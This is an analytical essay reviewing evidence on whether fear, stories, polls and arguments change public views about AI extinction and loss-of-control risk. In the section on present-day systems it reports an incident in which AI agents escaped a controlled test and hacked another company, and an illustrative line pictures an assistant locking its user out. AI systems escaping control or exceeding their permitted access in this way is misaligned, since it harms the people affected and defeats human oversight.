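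The health studies may also understate the problem for AI. When a health message says nothing about efficacy, people may still know what to do, as smokers already know they could stop smoking. The listener may have no idea what anyone could do about losing control of AI. If the friend suggests writing to her member of parliament, she could easily do it but might reasonably doubt that one letter would help. A frightening message that says nothing about efficacy could therefore work less well on her than the 0.21 suggests, although we can't tell from these studies how much less.

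### Do bleak forecasts cause disbelief?

The best-known evidence that bleak forecasts make people deny the problem comes from two experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They explain this by belief in a just world, the conviction that the world is orderly and people generally get what they deserve. A climate catastrophe would harm many people who did nothing to cause it. Someone who strongly believes in a just world can protect that belief by deciding that the climate isn't changing.

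The first experiment tested 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students answered questions about politics, global warming and whether the world is just, then read a news article. Half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as technology that reduces emissions, according to the association's *global warming warnings can backfire*. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

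In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's belief in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences, some like "Somehow justice will always prevail" and others like "Often, justice will not prevail", with each person getting only one kind. All of them then answered questions about how solid they thought the evidence for global warming was. Feinberg and Willer concluded from the two experiments that dire messages increase scepticism by threatening belief in a just world.

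The second experiment had about 22 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. It was less likely to detect smaller differences, so any effect it found is probably exaggerated. The first experiment was larger, but its two endings differed both in how frightening they were and in the solutions they offered, so the frightening ending may have put students off or the hopeful one may have won them over.

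Feinberg and Willer, with two colleagues, later questioned their own finding in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the original studies had too few participants and that public opinion had since changed. They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments. Some would use new materials to help separate the effect of a dire message from the effect of saying whether the problem can be solved.

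Findings in favour of fear can also fail to replicate. In 2018 Skurka and colleagues reported that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and increased their intention to become activists. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a database of replications, quotes its conclusion that the main effects did not replicate.

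### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

The climate study by Vlasceanu and colleagues is a much larger test of whether bleak messages cause disbelief. It tested eleven interventions, one of which used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to produce negative emotions, and none of them reduced average belief in climate change. This counts against a general tendency to deny frightening forecasts, but average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so most participants had little inclination to deny them.

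The doom-and-gloom intervention increased sharing the most, and sharing rose even among sceptics. But it appeared to reduce tree planting, and it lowered policy support among people with low or moderate initial belief. Whether someone would recommend the intervention would therefore depend on whether they measured sharing or tree planting.

The post that participants could share said that leaving meat and dairy out of two meals in three could cut food-related emissions by 60%. Frightened participants who shared it were therefore passing on advice that people could act on, as the efficacy account would predict. Sharing the post was also quicker and easier than the tree-planting task.

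Besides a lack of time, Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that tree planting may have fallen because people felt a few trees were futile against such a large problem. They also considered whether people who had shared a post felt they had done enough, but think this less likely because people who were willing to share generally planted more trees. That is weak evidence, since people who care about the climate would probably do more of both. The task also left little room for improvement, because about half of all participants completed all eight pages, and a message could lower their total but not raise it.

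In an article for Resilience, members of the team imagined someone who concludes that we are doomed and posts catastrophic memes instead of voting. They said this was pretty much what they had found. The experiment supports only a narrower claim about one post and one task. The team did not measure whether participants had given up hope or stopped voting.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), a later study, tested 17 climate advocacy interventions on 31,324 US residents. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages moved people to act. Even if positive messages work best, frightening ones could still work better than no message.

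### Does talk of extinction remind people of death?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people dismiss warnings about human extinction because such warnings remind them of their own death. This explanation comes first in their account, but they also blame people's poor grasp of exponential growth and difficulty in relating to abstract dangers. They also report a message test in which extinction did worst. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI.

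The argument has three premises:

- Reminders of death cause anxiety.
- People reduce the anxiety by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview, and by avoiding or rejecting whatever reminded them.
- Messages about extinction are reminders of this kind.

The first two come from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues developed in the 1980s. The third is an inference by Trippenbach and colleagues, who apply it to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

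Much of the theory's classic evidence concerns how people defend their worldview, not whether they believe warnings. In a 1989 study by Rosenblatt and colleagues, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, judges who had thought about their own deaths set higher bail for a woman accused of prostitution. They were harsher towards someone accused of breaking a moral rule, but that doesn't show they would have rejected a forecast.

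Part of this evidence has also been hard to reproduce. Seventeen laboratories in a project called Many Labs 4 repeated a 1994 experiment in which thinking about death strengthened Americans' preference for someone who praised the United States over someone who criticised it. They did not find the effect, even when they had advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory disputed the analysis. The result is a reason not to treat the second premise as an established principle of psychology, although one failed replication doesn't refute every prediction of a broad theory.

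The fear-appeal review offers a more direct test, because 89 of its 248 samples received messages that used the word "death". When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, these messages had an average effect of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.27), compared with 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44) for messages that did not mention death. The difference of 0.18 is about 2.4 times its standard error (about 0.076, calculated from the intervals), which is enough to be significant by the usual test. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat the two kinds of message as equally effective because the intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

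So mentioning death may have weakened the messages, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect, but the studies differed in other ways too, and this is one of many comparisons in the review. Messages that mentioned death were still persuasive on average. Their effect was 0.35 when researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks later, which is no sign of lasting rejection. Terror management theory itself predicts that people push thoughts of death away only at first.

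Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that people rarely search the internet for "AI extinction", despite years of public warnings. People may be avoiding the subject, but they may also find it implausible, have heard enough about it already or think there is nothing they can do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so the lack of searches doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern.

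### Two films about disaster

*The Day After*, an American television film broadcast in November 1983, showed the effects of a nuclear war on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. It is a difficult case for the mortality argument because it confronted a very large audience with mass death and yet, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, drew attention to the issue and mobilised the public. They cite a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak.

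They explain the exception by saying that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. People knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it weakens their first argument. If viewers could think about their own deaths when the danger was familiar, reminders of death are not enough to make people turn away, and unfamiliarity must explain much of the resistance to warnings about AI.

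Researchers also have trouble isolating the effect of such a film. Its broadcast was a national event followed by a televised discussion, so people who didn't watch it still heard about it. A change in opinion afterwards could come from the film, the publicity or the arguments about it. Viewers had chosen to watch, and may already have differed from people who didn't.

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the climate collapses into a new ice age within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers before and after they saw it. Afterwards, people were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they wanted to act. But they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than before. They also had trouble separating science from fiction and lacked information about what they could do.

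The film therefore seems to have made viewers more worried while making them think extreme events were less likely. They may have recognised that an ice age could not arrive in a week and become more doubtful about extreme events in general. A story in which AI destroys humanity overnight could likewise leave listeners more uneasy about AI but more confident that it won't destroy humanity. But the survey had no control group, so it can't rule out other reasons for the change. Viewers were also questioned straight after the film, so the survey can't show how long their worry lasted.

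### Fear and hope in articles about AI

An early experiment tested these emotions in articles about AI. Johanna, who posts under her first name, ran it for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. Each article described how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. One dealt only with the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

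The fearful article increased the perceived existential risk from AI the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the risk 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. If the article had driven many people into denial, more of its readers than of the control group should have chosen 1.

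Readers who felt more afraid tended to perceive more risk, as did readers who found the article more credible. Readers found the fearful article less credible, but it still increased perceived risk, so a frightening article that they trusted might have had a larger effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Fear again predicted more support. The hopeful article produced less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by making regulation seem more likely to work. This resembles the finding that fear appeals persuade better when they also tell people that they can do something effective about the threat, though here the government would act, not the reader.

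The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear predicted more support for a pause and hope predicted less. Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to read more and talk about the risks, and both emotions predicted those intentions. This is the opposite of turning away, at least in what people said they would do.

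Johanna asks readers to interpret her results with caution because, she says, she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had difficulty choosing the statistical analyses. A commenter on her post pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She also did not randomly assign people to feel afraid or to think regulation would work, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more inclined to think it effective.

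She advises people who write about AI risk to decide whether they want to raise perceived risk as far as possible or only to a certain level. The fearful article succeeded, but it left out the work under way to reduce the risk, which is a drawback for someone who wants readers to be better informed. If the friend also leaves this out, the listener may raise her 2% partly because she doesn't know about that work, and lower it again when she finds out.

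## Do arguments about AI risk change the minds of non-specialists?

The listener's estimate of 2% makes her less typical than her friend may think. Most Americans now say they worry about AI, and many see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity. The few studies of whether arguments change these views found modest average effects, and in two of them most people kept their original answer.

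### What the public believes in late 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that more respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

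Both results can be right, because people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason for concern but may not call the risk high.

Headline figures also depend on which answers a reporter adds together. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is true only if all three groups are counted (63%). Respondents chose between descriptions rather than giving probabilities, so the poll doesn't show how many Americans share the listener's 2%.

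People worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI systems acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a poll of 2,051 adults, although most of them worried about both. Loss of control over AI is therefore familiar to many people but is not their main fear.

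Many Americans also want AI companies to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). But CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether, since most thought the United States needed it to compete.

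The autumn polls followed weeks of news about AI researchers and company leaders who warned of catastrophe, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. But some of the high concern in the polls predates these warnings. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021.

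Concern about extinction from AI has risen mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, but perhaps they heard different arguments about them, trusted different people, or came to see concern about AI as a sign of which side someone is on.

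Few recent polls come from outside the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from early November. Of those surveyed, 59% considered fears that AI could escape human control justified, and 31% considered them exaggerated. Older Russians were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the ABC poll, young Americans were more negative than older ones, but that poll asked a different question, whether AI is bad for society.

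Someone can hold any of these beliefs without thinking much about the subject. Discussing another poll in The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public.

### Why some people reject warnings of extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares note that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in a poll that July.

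In another survey that year, researchers asked 1,101 Americans for their opinion of the statement and their reasons, then sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed with it. One answer could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
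| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection is about which risks should come first, not how likely they are. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still think that governments should deal with climate change first. More evidence that AI is dangerous might not change her answer, and a friend who assumes she rejects the danger will be arguing against something she doesn't believe. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war encouraged this objection. Younger people raised it more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), and many of them mentioned climate change.

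People who said "not yet" were often talking about today's systems. They seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, such as that dangerous systems are far away or that there will be time to react when they arrive. The friend could ask which of these the person holds. Some of those who trusted in human control believed that an AI system can do only what someone programs or tells it to do. Evidence can correct this belief because it is about the present.

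Only about ten of the 342 raised the listener's objection that loss of control is science fiction. Advocates who tone down their warnings to avoid sounding like a film may therefore be guarding against a rare objection. But people don't always know why they reject an idea, and some who wrote that AI would not cause extinction may have thought so because it sounded like a film. The survey is also three years old, and "not yet" may be a less common answer now.

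### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

In 2024, two people who had written up the main arguments for AI risk tested them on about 570 Americans in four informal polls. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

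The largest poll had about 500 participants. After reading the arguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the percentages cover all 500 participants, about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each person who changed had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would appear about 6 or 7% of the time. The arguments may have had a small effect, but the poll doesn't establish one.

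Some of the changes in people's estimates were noise. People changed their answers much more often when they used a slider, where it is hard to hit the same number twice, than when they typed a number or chose from ranges. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, yet it ranked third from last at raising estimates. They may have been judging its case about music, which was a good one. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an argument changed anyone's forecast, and someone who tests messages by asking people how convincing they are could choose the wrong one.

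Estimates of the risk rose most after arguments about human processes getting out of hand, such as AI giving people catastrophic tools or making events move too fast. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents had the next largest effect. This fits the polls, in which people worry more about misuse than about autonomous AI. But only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

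In an earlier round of about 40 people, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The counterarguments probably caused this, since estimates rose on average once the researchers removed them, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions.

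After reading reasons on both sides, these participants found that the reassuring ones outweighed the alarming ones. A campaigner might conclude that he should leave out the counterarguments. Someone who wants to inform people would need to know whether the participants' new estimates were better. That depends on how good the reasons were, which we can't tell from the direction in which people moved.

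### How an expert estimate can lower someone's fear

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which seems odd because people who warn about AI often cite worried experts. It probably did badly because most participants had started with a higher estimate of the risk than the expert figure they were given, which was around 5%. Their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 20% and learns that the typical expert puts it at 5%. If she averages the two, her estimate falls to 12.5%. Someone who starts at 2% and does the same ends up at 3.5%. The same information reassures the first person and frightens the second, even though both weigh it in the same way.

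People moved towards the figure they had been told, so this is not a backfire effect. The change in the person who started at 20% would disappoint anyone who wanted her to worry more, but she took the information seriously. It would look like backfire if people above 5% went higher and people below it went lower, compared with a group that did not read the figure.

The friend can therefore cite the 5% to the listener and expect her estimate to rise, if it changes at all. For a colleague at the same table who starts at 20%, the same figure would lower the estimate. If he doesn't mention it, the colleague might stay worried, but she would know less about what researchers think. He could also give her the researchers' average of 16.2%, which would lower her estimate by less than the 5% alone and give her a fuller account of the evidence.

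### Headlines about doom

Critics of extinction warnings say that the warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

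The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Evidently, a few headlines can shift opinion without much argument.

It is less clear that the headlines changed people's forecasts. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone might give a higher answer because AI now seemed more powerful, without expecting it to do what the headlines described. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments, but they stress the effect on capability.

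The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of 10, which was just short of significance after adjustment. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The published p-value for the third experiment implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. All groups still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

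These results come from asking people about both kinds of harm in a questionnaire, where they can rate both as serious without choosing between them. Readers' ratings don't measure what happens in newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and extinction could still crowd out other harms.

### An hour at Harvard

At the event that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended strongly on how much people had heard about the subject before.

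| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved further. A simpler explanation is that the arguments were new to them, while the others had already taken them into account. Newcomers may also have been more open to social pressure, or less able to spot weak steps in the arguments. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, which is a large increase after one evening given that researchers disagree on the question.

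The experts' average fell by 4 points because two of the ten chose a lower answer. Participants picked from ranges such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints, so two people each moving down one 20-point range would be enough to produce the drop. This doesn't show that the experts rejected the talk.

We can learn little from the event about people like the listener. The audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more than half of them began with an estimate of 40% or higher. About 180 people attended, but only 89 could be matched across both surveys, and those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been less impressed. There was no control group. The two people on stage also wrote the paper, and one of them, Soares, had co-written the book. The result would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated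 the study with a comparison audience, though none of this means that the two misreported the answers.

### Reading about danger, and the words for it

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested written warnings on a less committed audience, paid volunteers from an online research site. A "Doomsday" group of 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI's coming power to that of nuclear weapons.

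Afterwards these readers thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the answers were if views had changed than if they hadn't. The Bayes factor was about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for AI's effect on society. But the evidence on loss of control, the belief closest to the listener's forecast, was inconclusive.

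The result for society is the more trustworthy of the two changes, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, they answered different questions each time, in a fixed order. If people tend to give more doubtful answers to the later questions about testing, readers would seem to have lost faith in testing even if the articles had no effect. Comparing these readers with the study's other groups, who answered the same questions after reading neutral articles, would help rule this out, but the Doomsday analysis measured only change within the group.

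The study was mainly designed to test whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. The articles said that nobody understands either how the models "think" or the mechanisms behind them, depending on the version. The evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on all but one outcome, where it was inconclusive. Repeated exposure to human terms over years might still have an effect. In a single conversation, though, what the friend says the assistant did probably matters more than whether he says it "wanted to finish the job" or uses a more technical description.

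### Evidence from present-day systems

Several of the objections to the extinction statement were about what AI can do now, so evidence about current systems might persuade people when predictions do not. The closest thing to a test of this comes from Engagious, a consultancy that played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two versions of a message. The first cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

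The second version replaced the warnings with an account of an incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a sizeable persuasive effect and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to participants. Most had not heard of the incident.

The first version's choice of speakers may explain part of the difference. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Unlike a warning, an incident also lets people learn what happened without relying on anyone's prediction. A listener who thought AI systems could do only what their operators intended has to give up that belief. She doesn't have to conclude that humanity will lose control, since people found out about the attack and both companies survived it.

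The comparison is much weaker than an experiment because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two versions and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version included an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood, which may have made some doubters more receptive. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive the incident, the leaders' warnings, both or an unrelated text. It would then measure separately what they believe AI systems can do today and how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone could learn a lot about current systems without changing her estimate of the risk.

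In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. So if the friend mainly wants the listener to support such rules, he may not need to change her 2%.

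## Do stories and concrete harms work better for AI risk?

The friend could talk about jobs in the insurance office rather than about losing control of AI. People often tell campaigners to be "concrete", but this advice covers two separate choices, which can be combined in four ways. The friend can tell a story or give an argument, and can talk about extinction and loss of control or about harms closer to everyday life.

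| | Loss of control | A nearer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | "Firms are giving AI systems wider access and fewer checks, so nobody may be able to stop one in time." | "AI can already draft letters and sort claims, so insurers will need fewer clerks." |
| Story | "On Sunday Maria tried to stop the assistant, but her password no longer worked." | "In March Ahmed taught the new system to sort claims. In June his firm gave him notice." |

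The story about Ahmed differs from the argument about loss of control in both form and subject, so if the story works better, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Several tests of messages about AI have this problem.

### Killer robots and news items

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an early experiment on whether science fiction affects opinions about real technology. It concerned autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting films to frighten people. According to their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots". Before asking about the weapons, they asked half the sample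 which science-fiction films and series they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a detectable difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first. But this is a result for a subgroup, and science-fiction fans probably differ from other people in more than what they watch. The experiment also tested only a label and a reminder of stories people already knew, so it provides little evidence about what a new story would do.

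*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. It found no evidence that the fiction reduced their trust in politics. A story about a reckless AI company, written to win support for safety testing, could therefore have the unintended effect of making readers more willing to justify radical or violent action.

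The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, tested real news items in ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they watched a video or read an article. Like the Harvard event, the surveys had no control group, so the news items may not have caused all of the rise.

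Videos had a larger effect than articles, but they showed Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, whose fame could explain the difference. A video is also not necessarily a story, and Georgiadis leaves the effect of stories to future research.

### One victim or many

People often do more to help one identified person than to help many people they know only as a number. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save the same number of statistical ones, and discusses four possible causes of the effect.

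For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested whether something similar happens with AI. She and her colleagues summarised the thesis in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (2024). They wrote short texts about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one version of one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

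Concern rose after every kind of text, and slightly more after texts about a single victim (a difference of 0.06 points on the concern scale, p = .016). Readers also found the single-victim texts more vivid, and in a mediation analysis vividness accounted for most of the difference. Readers' sense of control over the risk accounted for almost none of it.

A caption in the summary contradicts this. It describes a graph as showing that readers found the single-victim texts less vivid than the statistical ones. The published figures support the main text. The analysis coded a single victim as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the indirect effect through vividness was −0.04, the product of two links:

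(effect of statistics on vividness) × (relation of vividness to concern) = −0.04

If more vivid texts are associated with more concern, the second link is positive. The first link, from statistics to vividness, must then be negative, so statistics made the texts less vivid. The caption could be right only if vividness reduced concern, which would contradict the advice to be vivid. The caption also codes the versions as 0 and 1, unlike the analysis, so it is probably wrong.

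This study is the closest thing to a comparison of stories and statistics for AI, and stories had a small advantage in it. But it measured concern, and the listener could worry more about AI without raising her 2% forecast. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* raised a related objection. He wrote that concern is reasonable to measure if people have understood something true, but a bad target otherwise. One of the researchers accepted that the outcome was imprecise. They also say they take no position on whether raising concern is good, and that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

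Extinction has no victims yet, so a writer who wants to describe one has to invent them. Of the texts they tested, the researchers call the one about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. They also suggest explaining the danger by saying that AI systems could earn money, rent more hardware and grow into a "population" of billions. That explanation may be easy to picture, but it has no victim, and they didn't test it.

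None of these studies compares a story about losing control with an argument about losing control, the two cells in the table's first column. Personal stories made satellite attacks feel closer in experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, but the experiments weren't about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that *AI 2027* seems unrealistic to many readers because people are bad at intuitively grasping exponential growth. They did not test this explanation, and readers may have other reasons to doubt the scenario.

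### Eighteen messages in competition

The most cited advice on subject matter comes from a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran for the Seismic Foundation on 20 and 21 October 2025. They surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

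They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so each saw every message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in all.

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as the most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as the least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times and was picked as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times would score 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as the most compelling as often as the least.

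MaxDiff is better than rating scales at separating messages that people like about equally. When people rate messages from 1 to 5, some give almost everything a 4 or 5, and generous raters are hard to compare with strict ones. MaxDiff avoids both problems by making people choose between messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme's result did not depend on one strong message. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

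Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible harms work better than abstract ones. The ranking of the themes only partly supports this, because mental health and inequality are closer to daily life than weapons of mass destruction but appear to have done worse. People may have found danger from weapons more familiar than danger from AI itself. The researchers think worries about world security may have raised the score for weapons.

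Job loss is also less of a present harm than it seems, since it can be close to people's lives without having happened yet. Ahmed may already have been dismissed, but the claim that AI will eliminate office work is a forecast, and the listener might reject it just as she rejects loss of control.

The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can change a theme's place in the ranking.

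Trippenbach and colleagues describe that message as storytelling and conclude that plain warnings about risk do better than vivid but detached stories. Their result is poor evidence about stories, because the message is a single sentence with no named character and hardly any events, and readers can't become absorbed in something that short. People may also have disliked the idea of using AI as a therapist or found the claim hard to believe. The victim study used longer texts and found a small advantage for individual cases, so the two results don't really conflict.

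### What a ranking can't show

MaxDiff compares messages only with one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score low even if all 18 are persuasive. Suppose four messages changed support for AI rules by the invented amounts below, and people could tell perfectly which had moved them most.

| Theme | Change in support, if all the messages work | Change in support, if half of them harm the cause or do nothing |
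|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +10 points | +4 points |
| Children | +8 points | +1 point |
| Weapons | +6 points | 0 points |
| Extinction | +4 points | −2 points |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but a campaigner who used the message about extinction would gain support in the first case and lose some in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a group that sees no message.

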